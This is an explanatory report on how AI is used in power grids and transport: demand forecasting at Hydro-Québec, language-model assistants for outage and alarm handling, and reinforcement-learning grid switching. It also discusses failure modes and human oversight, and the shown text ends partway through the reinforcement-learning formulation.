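# AI in Power Grids, Freight and Transport: How It Is Used and How It Can Fail

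## How grids, freight networks and transport are kept running, and what AI changes

Power grids, freight networks and transport systems only work if supply is continually matched to demand. Electricity generation has to match consumption, trucks have to be assigned to loads, and trains need free stretches of track. People in control rooms and dispatch offices have used computers to do this for decades. Operators are now adding artificial intelligence, mostly programs that learn patterns from past data, to forecast electricity demand, suggest actions to control-room staff, adjust the charging of cars and batteries, plan delivery routes and drive taxis.

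*AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises International Energy Agency surveys in which 70 percent of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23 percent for daily operations such as forecasting load. (Load means electricity demand, or a device or site that draws power.) The operators wanted software to advise on critical decisions but were sceptical of relying on it for more than advice. Part of the reason for such caution is that the physics of a grid leaves very little time to correct a mistake.

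### Balance and frequency

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators and batteries have to supply as much power as customers are using at each moment. An organisation called the system operator maintains this balance and keeps lines and equipment within their limits from minute to minute. One such operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), handles about 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

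The frequency of a grid's alternating current shows whether supply and demand are in balance across the whole network. The standard frequency is 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. In a conventional grid, the speed of the large generators sets the frequency, and all of them turn in step. When customers draw more power than the power stations feed in, the missing energy comes from the generators' motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises.

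The initial rate of change follows from a short formula:

df/dt = ΔP · f₀ / (2E)

Here f is the frequency, and df/dt is its change per second just after the disturbance. ΔP is the power imbalance, generation minus demand, so it is negative when a power station goes offline. f₀ is the normal frequency, and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines at that frequency. If ΔP is in gigawatts and E is in gigawatt-seconds, df/dt is in hertz per second. The 2 appears because the energy of a rotating machine grows with the square of its speed, so a machine that loses 1 percent of its energy loses only about half a percent of its speed.

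*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, works through an example of an imaginary grid. Thirty identical generators of 1,000 megawatts (MW) each meet a demand of 30,000 MW, about the average for Florida. One generator fails. The other 29 together store about 115 gigawatt-seconds of energy, so the frequency starts to fall from 60 hertz at 1 × 60 / (2 × 115), or 0.26 hertz per second. If nothing else responds, it reaches 59.5 hertz in about two seconds. In most of the United States, automatic switches begin cutting off customers at that frequency to save the rest of the grid.

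How fast the frequency falls depends on the size of both the grid and the loss. A grid twice as large that loses the same generator has twice the stored energy, so its frequency falls half as fast. On the original grid, a loss of 2,000 MW would bring the frequency to the threshold in about one second, while a loss of 500 MW would take more than six seconds. Both times account for motors drawing less power as they slow.

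A sudden drop in demand causes the opposite problem. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability on the continent, issued a voluntary guideline on very large new customers, including data centres. NERC had observed such customers cutting their consumption, or making it swing rapidly, within seconds. That leaves system operators little or no room to respond in real time, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026).

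### Control from seconds to a day ahead

No person can respond usefully within two seconds, so the first layer of control is automatic. Each participating generator has a governor, a device that senses the drop in speed and, without instruction from the control room, opens a valve to let in more steam or water. This only helps if the generator has been running below full output. In the example above, every machine was already at its limit, so the governors could not have increased output.

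Over the following seconds and minutes, the system operator signals selected power plants to adjust their output, which brings the frequency back to normal and frees the fastest responders for the next event. Meanwhile, dispatch software recalculates every few minutes how much each running plant should produce. The slowest routine layer is the day-ahead schedule, which determines which plants will run and is set early because some large plants need hours to start. Dispatch and day-ahead scheduling both use forecasts. According to CSIS, predictions minutes to hours ahead help operators balance the grid in real time, and predictions hours to days ahead let them schedule reserves.

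Operating reserve is generation, storage or demand reduction held ready to cover forecast errors and sudden losses. How much a grid needs depends largely on the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major component, such as a generator, a transformer or a transmission line. In an invented example, demand is 30,000 MW and each generator can produce up to 1,000 MW. Thirty generators could meet that demand, but the operator runs thirty-one, each at about 968 MW. If one fails, the other thirty can rise to 1,000 MW each and still meet demand, provided they increase output fast enough. The grid then satisfies the rule for generators, but the operator has to run a machine that is not strictly needed on a normal day.

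The same logic applies to power lines. If two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW, the operator may not send 2,000 MW down the pair, because if one failed, the other would have to carry twice its capacity. The unused capacity is a safety margin, and an optimising program that treated it as available would make a serious error.

Once a component has failed, the margin that absorbed the failure may be used up. Operators then have to rearrange generation and power flows so that the grid could survive the next single loss. The rule gives them time to do this, but it protects the grid much less when two components fail together.

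### Plan, dispatch and recovery in freight and transport

Freight and transport networks have a similar structure but work on longer timescales. A road haulier decides well in advance which depots will serve which customers and how many trucks it needs. On the day, a dispatcher assigns loads to vehicles and drivers. When a truck breaks down or a customer's loading bay is shut, the dispatcher spends the rest of the shift on recovery, which means moving loads to other vehicles, changing the order of stops and deciding who gets a late delivery.

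A railway's operating plan is its timetable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes rescheduling and rerouting trains after a delay or track closure as a significant challenge, which human operators have traditionally handled with software support. Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System, for instance, monitors traffic in real time and offers staff routing options. Air traffic management divides its work more formally, into strategic planning months to years before a flight, pre-tactical planning days to hours before, and tactical control while the aircraft is in operation. The capacity of a piece of airspace depends mainly on how many aircraft the controllers can monitor at once.

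Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared electricity, rail and air traffic and found that the decisions were quite similar across the three, with the closest match between rail and air. The consequences of a bad decision differed much more. A parcel can sit in a depot overnight and a train can wait at a signal, so people running these networks usually have minutes or hours to act, compared with seconds on a grid. But delays spread, because a stationary train occupies track that the next one needs and a delayed crew misses its following departure. Transport networks also have no equivalent of grid frequency, a single reading that reveals an imbalance anywhere in the system, so their controllers have to piece the situation together from many separate reports.

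### Which of this software is AI

Much of the automation described so far involves no learning. A switch that disconnects customers at 59.5 hertz follows a rule that an engineer wrote. Dispatch software is usually an optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest or fastest plan that satisfies a set of equations. In another example with invented numbers, one plant can produce 600 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, a second produces at $50, and demand is 800 MW. The optimiser runs the first plant at full output and takes 200 MW from the second. If the line from the cheaper plant can carry only 500 MW, the optimiser takes 500 MW from that plant and 300 MW from the other. Engineers specified the costs, the limits and the goal, and anyone can check the result against them.

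A learned system is software whose behaviour is fitted to data. Some are simple. ERCOT counts linear regression, which fits a straight line to past observations, as one of its machine-learning techniques, and gives the example of forecasting demand from temperature and time of day. More complex systems include neural networks with many layers, whose workings even specialists find hard to follow.

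The word "AI" is often used for both optimisers and learned systems. ERCOT applies it to any system or algorithm that does tasks usually requiring human intelligence. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) starts from a US statutory definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A dispatch optimiser from the 1990s could arguably qualify under either definition. A narrower term that covers only learned systems is more useful for tracing failures, because the two kinds of software go wrong differently. When an optimiser produces a bad plan, an engineer can look for a wrong equation, a missing limit or a faulty input. When a learned system produces one, the cause may be a situation that its training data did not cover rather than a faulty line of code.

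In practice, the optimiser relies on the learned forecast. If the forecast predicts 700 MW and customers draw 800 MW, the optimiser will correctly schedule generation for 700 MW, and operating reserve has to supply the other 100 MW.

Learned systems so far play a modest part in that chain. In August 2025, the uses ERCOT listed as current were a tool that forecasts battery charge levels and large flexible loads, and a detector of unusual market prices. It saw large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as supporting tools under expert oversight, because their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. Learned systems have a similarly modest role in railways, where traffic management still relies heavily on optimisation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues point to growing interest in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards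 and penalties. Much of this learning takes place in simulators.

### Three degrees of authority

The damage a wrong output can do depends heavily on how much authority the software has to act on it. At the lowest level, the system advises by producing a forecast or a suggestion, and a person decides. At the next level, it acts within fixed limits. For example, a battery controller might choose when to charge and discharge, while a separate check called an action filter blocks any command that would overload the local line. At the highest level, the system acts alone, with no person approving its actions and no separate limit narrower than the task itself. A driverless taxi driving through a junction comes close to this.

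Other schemes divide systems differently. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has four levels. In the two lowest, a person either makes the decision or has to confirm the system's action, and both amount to advice in the sense used here. In the third, a person supervises, but the system can work almost without intervention under normal conditions. In the fourth, no person is in the loop. This scheme sorts systems by human involvement, which differs slightly from sorting them by limits on action. For example, a battery controller with strict limits may have nobody watching it and may still be safer than a supervised system without limits.

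Supervision also takes time. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) makes greater autonomy in critical infrastructure conditional on people being able to monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time, and on people still making the high-consequence decisions. That test is workable for a day-ahead schedule or a train diversion, but hard to apply to the first two seconds after a generator fails, when no handover to a person could be fast enough. For those seconds, people have to decide beforehand, by setting the system's limits and choosing its fallback, the simpler mode it enters when its normal controller is unavailable or not trusted.

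Stewart and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, reach a compatible view by ranking uses of AI according to the possible consequences if a system failed or an attacker manipulated it. In their examples, autonomous real-time control of the grid has the highest consequence and predictive maintenance the lowest. For high-consequence actions, they suggest hybrid designs with fallback and manual modes. They based the ranking on structured judgement about possible harm rather than a count of actual incidents, and they warn that it would change with how a utility installs and relies on a system. A system's formal level of authority can mislead for the same reason, because an advisory tool is in effect making the decisions if control-room staff accept its every suggestion.

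### Distribution shift, cascades and common causes

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Similarly, a driver who has learned to brake only on dry roads may brake too late on the first icy morning. For grids, Stewart and colleagues list the failure of models trained on historical data among the operational risks. Data centres are one reason to expect such failures, because their consumption follows computing work, whereas traditional forecasts depend on variables such as weather and time of day. A model that has predicted past demand accurately can therefore be wrong about next year's.

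In a cascading failure, each component that fails puts more strain on others, which makes them fail too. Power lines can fail this way when the flow from a lost line moves onto its neighbours, and the N-1 rule exists largely to stop the sequence at its first step. Learned systems could start a cascade as well as be disrupted by one. Stewart and colleagues warn that if AI controlled the protective switches that isolate faults, incorrect decisions could lead to cascading outages.

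In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once for one shared reason. Two alarm clocks plugged into the mains both stop in a power cut, although neither is defective and neither affected the other. A third mains clock would stop too, but a battery in one of them would keep it running. Backup equipment protects against faults that occur separately, so copies of the same learned system can be poor backups for one another. If the same model runs at a hundred sites and the weather is unlike any in its training data, all hundred copies may make the same mistake at the same time.

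## Forecasting electricity demand and scheduling supply

A day-ahead schedule starts with an estimate of how much electricity customers will use in each hour of the next day. An estimate that is too high wastes money and resources, and one that is too low can lead to a major outage. *Analyse de l'impact des variables météorologiques sur la prévision de la demande* (Hébert-Pinard, 2023) describes these consequences for Hydro-Québec, the state-owned utility in Quebec, Canada. Hydro-Québec has run neural networks and older statistical models side by side, which makes it a useful case.

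### From weather to a demand curve

A demand forecast uses three kinds of input. Weather determines how much heating and air conditioning people need. The calendar separates working days from weekends and holidays. Recent demand reflects much of what the first two leave out, such as a large factory that has shut for repairs.

Weather strongly affects electricity demand in Quebec, where many homes have electric heating. Consumption is high in deep cold and rises again in summer heat, a pattern that Hydro-Québec engineer Stéphane Dellacherie calls the "banana curve". A one-degree change in temperature in Montreal can shift demand by 100 MW, according to a summary of his talk by LF Energy (2024), an open-source software project of the Linux Foundation.

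Hébert-Pinard tested which weather measurements improve a forecast, using both a linear model and a neural network, and searched through combinations of 15 weather stations. The best results came from adding dew point (a measure of humidity), sunshine and wind speed, with readings from Montreal, Québec City and Shawinigan. On data from 2012 to 2019, the average error was 1.32 percent, compared with 1.69 percent for the control model. But too many inputs, or badly chosen ones, can slow a model down and make it less accurate.

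A neural network turns the inputs into a forecast through layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The last layer gives a figure for each hour. During training, a program repeatedly compares these figures with what customers used on past days and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

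LF Energy reports that Hydro-Québec's forecasting library includes two designs suited to sequences. Temporal convolutional networks pass the same small filter along past hours, so they can pick out a pattern such as the morning rise in demand wherever it occurs. Transformers, which are also the basis of chatbots, calculate how much each past hour should count towards the forecast for a given future hour. The library produces both single demand curves and probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of possible demand for each hour.

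Hydro-Québec uses AI to forecast demand up to 36 hours ahead, and to make hourly forecasts ten to twelve days ahead and up to 42 days ahead, according to the business news site Verdict. The longest forecasts use historical normal weather instead of a weather forecast, so they cannot account for a particular cold snap. The company also plans to begin forecasting demand separately for more than 350 substations in 2028. Regional errors can cancel out in a forecast for the whole province, but they still matter for the power lines that serve each area.

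### From the curve to plants and reserve

The system operator's optimiser uses the demand curve to choose which plants run each hour, accounting for how long each takes to start and stop. Engineers call this unit commitment.

In a hypothetical example, demand will reach 30,000 MW at 8 a.m., and one coal plant needs ten hours to start, so it can help meet that peak only if the operator orders it to start by 10 p.m. the night before. If the forecast for 8 a.m. is 28,000 MW, the optimiser may leave the plant off. By the time demand rises above the forecast, only imports, batteries and fast-starting plants can fill the gap.

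The operator can use the range of a probabilistic forecast to set its reserve. Suppose the central forecast is 30,000 MW, with a 5 percent chance that demand will exceed 30,500 MW. The operator might hold 500 MW for forecast error and another 1,000 MW for the loss of its largest generator. On a day with a wider range, it would hold more. This method protects the grid only if the range widens on days when the forecast is less reliable.

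### Measuring forecast error

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ |A − F| / A

A is the actual demand in an hour, F is the forecast for that hour, n is the number of hours, and Σ means the sum over those hours. In an invented example, demand is 30,000 MW in the first hour against a forecast of 29,700 MW, and 20,000 MW in the second against a forecast of 20,400 MW. The errors are 1 percent and 2 percent, so the MAPE is 1.5 percent. MAPE does not show whether a forecast was too high or too low, although only the first error, where demand exceeded the forecast, would have drawn on the reserve.

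Probabilistic forecasts need a different score, because a range can be too wide or too narrow as well as in the wrong place. A common choice is the pinball loss. It applies to a level q that demand should stay below with probability p. If actual demand is A, the loss is:

p × (A − q) when A is above q

(1 − p) × (q − A) when A is below q

If p is 0.9 and the forecast q is 31,000 MW, demand of 31,400 MW gives a loss of 0.9 × 400, or 360, while demand of 30,600 MW gives a loss of 0.1 × 400, or 40. Because the penalty is uneven, the best value of q for p = 0.9 is the level that demand exceeds one time in ten. Forecasters average the loss over many hours and several values of p, and a lower score is better.

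### How a good average can hide a bad day

Suppose one model is wrong by 1.5 percent every day of the year. Another is wrong by 1.3 percent on 360 days and by 6 percent on the other five. The second model has a lower average error over the year, about 1.36 percent, but it could cause far more trouble because of its errors on those five days.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that demand is 30,000 MW and the grid has 1,500 MW in reserve. If the forecast is too low by 1.5 percent of demand, or 450 MW, the reserve covers the error and leaves 1,050 MW, enough to replace a failed 1,000 MW generator. If the forecast is too low by 6 percent on an unfamiliar day, or 1,800 MW, supply falls 300 MW short even with every generator working. If a 1,000 MW generator then failed, the shortfall would grow to 1,300 MW.

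The operator would usually have some warning, since this kind of error builds up over minutes or hours as demand moves away from the forecast. It could buy power from neighbouring grids, bring fast-starting plants online or ask large customers to cut back. If those measures fell short, it would have to disconnect customers.

Averaging causes the same problem with probabilistic forecasts. If demand exceeds the forecast's 90 percent level in 10 percent of the year's hours, the forecast looks well calibrated, even if most of those hours fall in a few heatwaves. Forecasters can reduce the problem by scoring extreme days separately or by counting large errors. Hébert-Pinard, for instance, recorded how often each month the forecast was wrong by more than 1,000 MW.

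### Hydro-Québec's old and new models

In 2018, Hydro-Québec tested a simple neural network that forecast the load of a single substation. The results compared so well with the existing forecasts that the company began a research project. Verdict reports that the company put deep neural networks into production in October 2023, after five years of research, although the same article dates their daily use from 2024. The research serves the company's energy traders and the staff who plan the power system's operation, according to Hydro-Québec's *Annual Review 2024*.

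The older models also learn from data, but within a structure that engineers chose. They consist of dozens of mathematical functions with hundreds of adjustable parameters. ENLSIP, a program from the 1980s, fits the parameters to past demand. Hydro-Québec has used it for decades, according to a talk description from JuliaCon, a conference on the Julia programming language.

ENLSIP minimises the squared differences between the model and the data within limits that the engineers set. Borie (2024) explains in *Enlsip.jl* that these limits can come from physical models and are relevant because the company's forecasting is high-risk. For example, a limit could ensure that colder winter weather never lowers the forecast for heating, which a standard neural network does not guarantee.

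On 22 May 2024, during a heatwave, the older of Hydro-Québec's two legacy models forecast the usual fall in load, but load did not fall, and an operator had to make corrections of 1,500 MW. The neural network predicted this correctly. Verdict attributes this account to the company's own assessment of its AI in 2024.

At 100 MW per degree, an error of 1,500 MW corresponds to a 15-degree change in Montreal's temperature. Day-ahead weather forecasts are usually off by much less than that, so the error probably came mainly from how the older model estimated demand from the weather.

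The software that failed was therefore a conventional statistical model, and the neural network did better. But this result covers a single day and comes from the company's own assessment, and Verdict does not report how the second legacy model performed. Quebec gets most of its power from hydroelectric plants, which can change their output within minutes. A late correction of the same size would be harder to absorb on a grid that relies on slow-starting steam plants.

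LF Energy's summary adds that the networks reduced human intervention in forecasting by 95 percent and predicted demand spikes during a polar vortex, when temperatures fell to −40°C. These are also the company's claims, and the summary gives no average error for the networks in daily use. Hébert-Pinard's 1.32 percent figure comes from historical data. The same accuracy is harder to achieve in live operation, where the weather forecast may be wrong.

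Hydro-Québec's argument for neural networks depends mainly on the days when its older forecasts are least accurate. Sylvain Clermont, lead author of a United Nations case study on the company's use of AI, told Verdict that both kinds of model are fairly accurate on a typical day. In his view, the reason to switch is that the few bad days are getting worse and more frequent, and the older forecast now misses actual demand on those days by hundreds of megawatts.

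Hydro-Québec uses the neural networks as its main model but still runs its older models, so that staff can investigate when the forecasts differ widely. Clermont expects the company to retire the older models once it is confident in the new ones. The company would then lose an independent check unless it replaced them with another. A second neural network trained on the same data would be a weaker check, as would a forecast that several operators buy from the same supplier.

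### Evidence from other utilities

Other utilities have published few measured results. *Powering Intelligence* (2026), a report from EHRC, Canada's electricity workforce organisation, lists TransAlta and BC Hydro as users of AI for load forecasting and describes a pilot at Saint John Energy that produces 35-day demand forecasts. These utilities found the technology useful enough to adopt or try, but the report gives no error figures to show how much AI improves on their previous forecasts.

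*Automated Deep Learning for Load Forecasting* (Keisler, 2024) describes a program that automatically designs neural networks and selects their inputs. Some of these networks beat the leading existing methods at forecasting French national electricity demand.

Amara-Ouali (2025), in *"Explainable" neural networks to model electricity consumption in a decentralised grid*, considers one existing method, generalised additive models, to be the state of the art. These models add up a separate curve for each input, such as temperature or time of day, so an engineer can plot each curve and check whether it makes sense. They work less well with links between regions and with many interacting inputs, and Amara-Ouali proposes using neural networks for these cases.

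A forecast that staff cannot explain is harder to correct under pressure. Utilities now use AI to forecast demand, but uneven results and outputs they cannot audit are holding back wider use, according to Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026). Utilities can partly address this by measuring how much each input contributed to a forecast. Hébert-Pinard did this with Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages the effect of adding one input to different combinations of the others. This can show that a forecast depended heavily on wind speed, for example, but not whether it should have.

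### The lockdowns of 2020

A heatwave in May is unusual, but a model's training data will normally include hot days and May days, even if few days were both. The lockdowns of 2020 were much further from anything in the data, because offices closed, industries stopped and people stayed at home almost overnight. Clermont told Verdict that grid operators had no historical demand curve for such an event. EHRC reports that models trained on pre-pandemic data failed to adjust and gave inaccurate load projections. Neither source gives the size of the errors.

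An example with invented numbers shows why such a model recovers slowly. On the first Tuesday of a lockdown, the weather is normal and the calendar input marks an ordinary working day, so the model forecasts 30,000 MW. Customers use 27,000 MW, so the forecast is 11 percent too high. Suppose the model gives equal weight to the normal weekday pattern and the previous day's demand. On Wednesday, it forecasts 28,500 MW. If demand stays at 27,000 MW, this is still more than 5 percent too high, and the forecast remains at that level until someone retrains the model or corrects it by hand.

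Retraining creates a different risk when the lockdown ends. A model fitted mainly to the lockdown weeks would still forecast 27,000 MW on the day people returned to work and demand rose back to 30,000 MW. The 3,000 MW shortfall would be twice the reserve in the earlier example. Forecasters therefore have to judge how quickly to reduce the weight given to old data before they know whether the change in demand will last.

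Hydro-Québec put its neural networks into production more than three years after the first lockdowns, so they have not faced a comparable shock in service. Their success in the May heatwave is evidence that they can handle unusual weather. An abrupt change in how people use electricity is a harder test, because the weather and calendar inputs may not reflect it.

### Forecasting wind and solar output

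On grids with a lot of wind and solar power, operators need to forecast wind and solar output as well as demand. They subtract the expected output from expected demand to get net load, which other plants, storage and imports have to supply.

Wind power is difficult to forecast because the power in moving air rises with the cube of its speed. Below a turbine's maximum output, wind 10 percent slower than forecast reduces the available power by about 27 percent. In a storm, turbines may shut down to prevent damage, going from full output to none. Solar output depends on the timing and thickness of clouds. Rooftop panels complicate forecasts further because the grid operator often sees their output only as a drop in customers' demand.

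MAPE also works badly for solar forecasts because output is zero at night and the formula would divide by zero. Forecasters usually express the error as a share of installed capacity instead.

Learned systems can combine weather forecasts with recent output from each site, but like demand models, they are vulnerable to unfamiliar conditions. EHRC reports that grid operators' machine-learning forecasts of wind and solar power became less accurate during climate anomalies, but it again gives no figures.

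Forecasts of demand and wind output can be wrong at the same time, because both rely on the same weather forecast. Suppose the forecast is for a mild, windy evening, but the evening turns out cold and still. Heating raises demand 900 MW above the forecast, and wind output is 1,000 MW below it. A reserve of 1,500 MW could cover either error alone, but together they exceed it by 400 MW.

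## AI advice and automatic switching in grid control rooms

When demand rises above the forecast and wind output falls below it, control-room staff must decide which plants to start, which maintenance to postpone and how to relieve overloaded lines. They already have software that collects measurements, raises alarms and simulates the loss of components. Developers are now adding two kinds of machine-learning system. Language-model assistants turn alarms, maintenance requests and written procedures into text for staff to act on. Reinforcement-learning programs choose switching actions themselves, though so far mainly in simulators.

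### What a language-model assistant reads and returns

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from the text so far. On its own it has no information about the present state of a grid, and it can produce fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. Developers therefore connect the model to other software. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant documents, such as past requests and operating procedures, and adds them to the model's input so that it can refer to them in its answer. An agent is a language model that can also run other programs, such as a power-flow solver, which calculates how much power each line would carry.

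The specialised vocabulary of grid operation is one obstacle. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, gives the example "Which outages impact COI?" A general chatbot might take COI to mean a certificate of insurance, but grid operators in the western United States mean the California-Oregon Intertie, a group of high-voltage lines. They also use "outage" for any equipment that is out of service, often for planned maintenance, whether or not customers lose power. To answer the question, an assistant needs a dictionary of such terms and a current list of outages.

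Retrieval makes false answers less likely, but the search may return an outdated procedure, or the model may misinterpret the right one. At a 2026 panel that Khuhro summarised, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models make up types of grid data and sometimes write database queries in the wrong language. His laboratory's design gives the model data in a standard format, the Common Information Model, and uses conventional solvers for the physics. If an agent suggests a way to relieve an overloaded line, a solver can calculate the new flows and check whether the grid could withstand losing another component. The solver needs accurate data, and Anderson also warned that out-of-date measurements could lead to invalid advice and potentially to cascading failures.

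### Outage requests in California

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) has one of the best-documented assistants of this kind. Power companies send California ISO requests to take generators and lines out of service, and staff check each request for errors and study its effect on the grid. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare the work to airport security, because staff have to verify every entry and one error can have serious consequences.

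The California ISO also oversees reliability for much of the western United States. In that role it receives more than 500 new outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Khuhro estimates that analysts spend roughly 40 hours reviewing each day of outages.

In 2025, the California ISO began testing an assistant called Genie, which the software company OATI had built for it. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI first held sessions with more than 200 staff to learn how they worked. It then adapted its models using past outages, operating procedures and the California ISO's dictionary of terms. By July, operators were testing four agents one at a time to find errors before combining them.

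In a hypothetical case, a company asks to take a transformer out of service on Thursday, and its engineer adds a free-text note about a nearby line. One agent picks out the keywords in the note and flags a mismatch with the equipment named on the form. Another finds a similar outage from two years earlier, when staff had to limit the flow on that line. A third puts both findings into an overnight report. In the morning, a reviewer reads it, checks the evidence and decides whether to approve the request.

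Khuhro, a senior vice president at OATI, describes Genie as live in production. Citing a presentation by the California ISO's Gopakumar Gopinathan, he reports that it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), the notice for an OATI-sponsored conference session that February, had already referred to deployment in an operational environment but described the platform as still in development. The supplier and its customer therefore both say that staff use the tool, but nobody independent appears to have published an evaluation of how well it works.

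The software takes eight minutes to process 500 requests, or less than a second each. This can't be compared directly with the 40 hours of analysts' time, because analysts still review the results. Latitude Media reported in 2025 that the California ISO was still working out how long a review took without Genie, so that it could measure any saving. Khuhro gives no figure for review time with the tool.

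He also gives no error rates, which matter more for reliability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 500 requests contain a serious mistake, and Genie flags 9 of them along with 40 sound requests. Reviewers who read only the 49 flagged requests would save most of their time but miss one serious mistake. They could still catch it if they read the other 451 too, but they would save much less time. When someone at the panel asked about missed events, the speakers recommended comparing AI results with older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That defence only works if people keep checking requests that the software has passed.

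Genie checks requests and reports, and the California ISO's staff make the decisions. It does not restore power after a blackout, though an OATI executive's statement to Latitude Media that California would be the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI" could suggest that it does. Khuhro lists "autonomous agents" among Genie's parts. These start an analysis or raise an alert by themselves when conditions change, and he describes none that operates equipment.

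### Making sense of alarms

Maintenance requests arrive days or months ahead, so staff have time to correct a bad suggestion. They have much less time when responding to alarms. A storm can trip several lines within minutes, and each lost line sets off more alarms about voltages, flows and missing measurements.

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is developing eGridGPT, an assistant for such situations. In *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) see control rooms as a natural place for AI because they handle so much data and so many decisions. About 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

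In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki relates the design of eGridGPT to a theory of how experienced people make quick decisions. An operator notices an alarm, recalls a similar case, tests a response in a simulation and then acts. In eGridGPT, a language model helps interpret the alarms and find the relevant instructions. A digital twin, a software model of the grid that follows its live measurements, runs the simulations. A third component displays the results. The planned uses include sorting 1,000 alarms an hour and studying 1,000 outage scenarios in half an hour.

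One part of the project is an alarm tool called SEA-IT. In Kroposki's example, the tool reports that lines at many substations are down and no measurements are coming in, and offers to restart the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and offers to repeat the power-flow calculation. Finally, it reports falling frequency and offers to change the generators' output. The operator responds to each prompt with Y or N. The tool also warns that an energy emergency may be developing and brings up the procedure for it.

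Those three questions look alike on the screen but carry different risks. An unnecessary calculation wastes a little time, but changing generation when it isn't needed could make the imbalance worse. An operator who has just approved two harmless steps may approve the third too quickly.

Kroposki writes that operators most need help in emergencies. But emergencies are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. The obstacles Choi (2026) lists in *Control Room of the Future* include extreme cases that AI has never trained on and a lack of training data, which arises because confidentiality agreements protect operators' records. Security rules are another obstacle. SEA-IT runs on local computers, and Kroposki writes that the rules currently allow no cloud services in control rooms. But Khuhro reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has pointed to cloud-based designs that comply.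 Neither Kroposki nor Choi names a control room that uses eGridGPT in live operation, so it is best regarded as a research project.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, has an alarm tool called aLLarMa that anyone can try online. EPRI (2026) demonstrates it on a single substation in slides from March. A user types a request, such as one for all voltage alarms, and gets a diagram, a table and a written explanation. Users can choose the length of the explanation, with longer ones for novices than for experts. The tool can also find "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly and may hide more important ones. EPRI added basic suggested actions in 2026.

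EPRI claims that the tool's built-in guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" and that it keeps operational data separate from the language model. If the table comes directly from a database, the model cannot add an imaginary alarm to it. But the model could still misinterpret the question and request the wrong table, or explain the right table badly. EPRI presents no test results to support its claim about hallucinations, and a public demonstration does not show that operators rely on the tool during a real disturbance.

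### How a program learns to switch a grid

A reinforcement-learning program chooses actions itself, while a language-model assistant leaves the choice to a person. On a grid, the program's task is usually to prevent overloads by rerouting power.

This is possible because many substations have two busbars, heavy conductors that lines, generators and customers connect to. Staff can join the busbars or keep them apart, and choose which busbar each piece of equipment connects to.

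In an invented example, two power plants at the same substation produce 500 MW and 400 MW. Two lines carry the combined 900 MW to a city, and each has a limit of 550 MW. When the substation's busbars are joined, the first line carries 600 MW and the second carries 300 MW, because the first has half as much electrical resistance to flow. This overloads the first line. Staff then separate the busbars, with the larger plant and the first line on one and the smaller plant and the second line on the other. The lines now carry 500 MW and 400 MW, both within their limits, and neither plant has had to change its output.

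But the same action also changes the effect of the next failure. Losing the first line would push all 900 MW onto the second if the busbars were joined, but would cut off the larger plant and its 500 MW if they were apart. The operator has to check both possibilities under the N-1 rule before deciding whether the change is worth making.

A substation with six connections, each of which can go to either of two busbars, has 32 different arrangements. Ten such substations have about a million billion combinations, though many would be useless. Searching these in a few minutes can be difficult for an optimiser. A trained program does its searching beforehand, so it needs only a fraction of a second to suggest an action.

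Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, sets out the problem in a common form. At step t, the state sₜ describes the grid. It includes generator output, demand, the current connections and the loading of every line, which is the flow divided by the line's limit. A loading above 1 is an overload. Some programs also receive forecasts for the next few steps. The program chooses an action aₜ, and the grid moves to its next state:

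sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ)

Here f stands for the physics of the grid, and wₜ for events outside the program's control, such as a change in wind or the loss of a line. The actions generally include disconnecting or reconnecting a line, rearranging a substation and changing the output of generators.

A neural network gives each action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each action's probability is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these values for all actions. If three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the program chooses them with probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program therefore sometimes tries an action with a lower score, which may turn out well.

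After each step, the program receives a reward rₜ. Malik's rewards penalise overloads and grid collapse and encourage the program to keep the grid running. Training seeks the highest average value of the total:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

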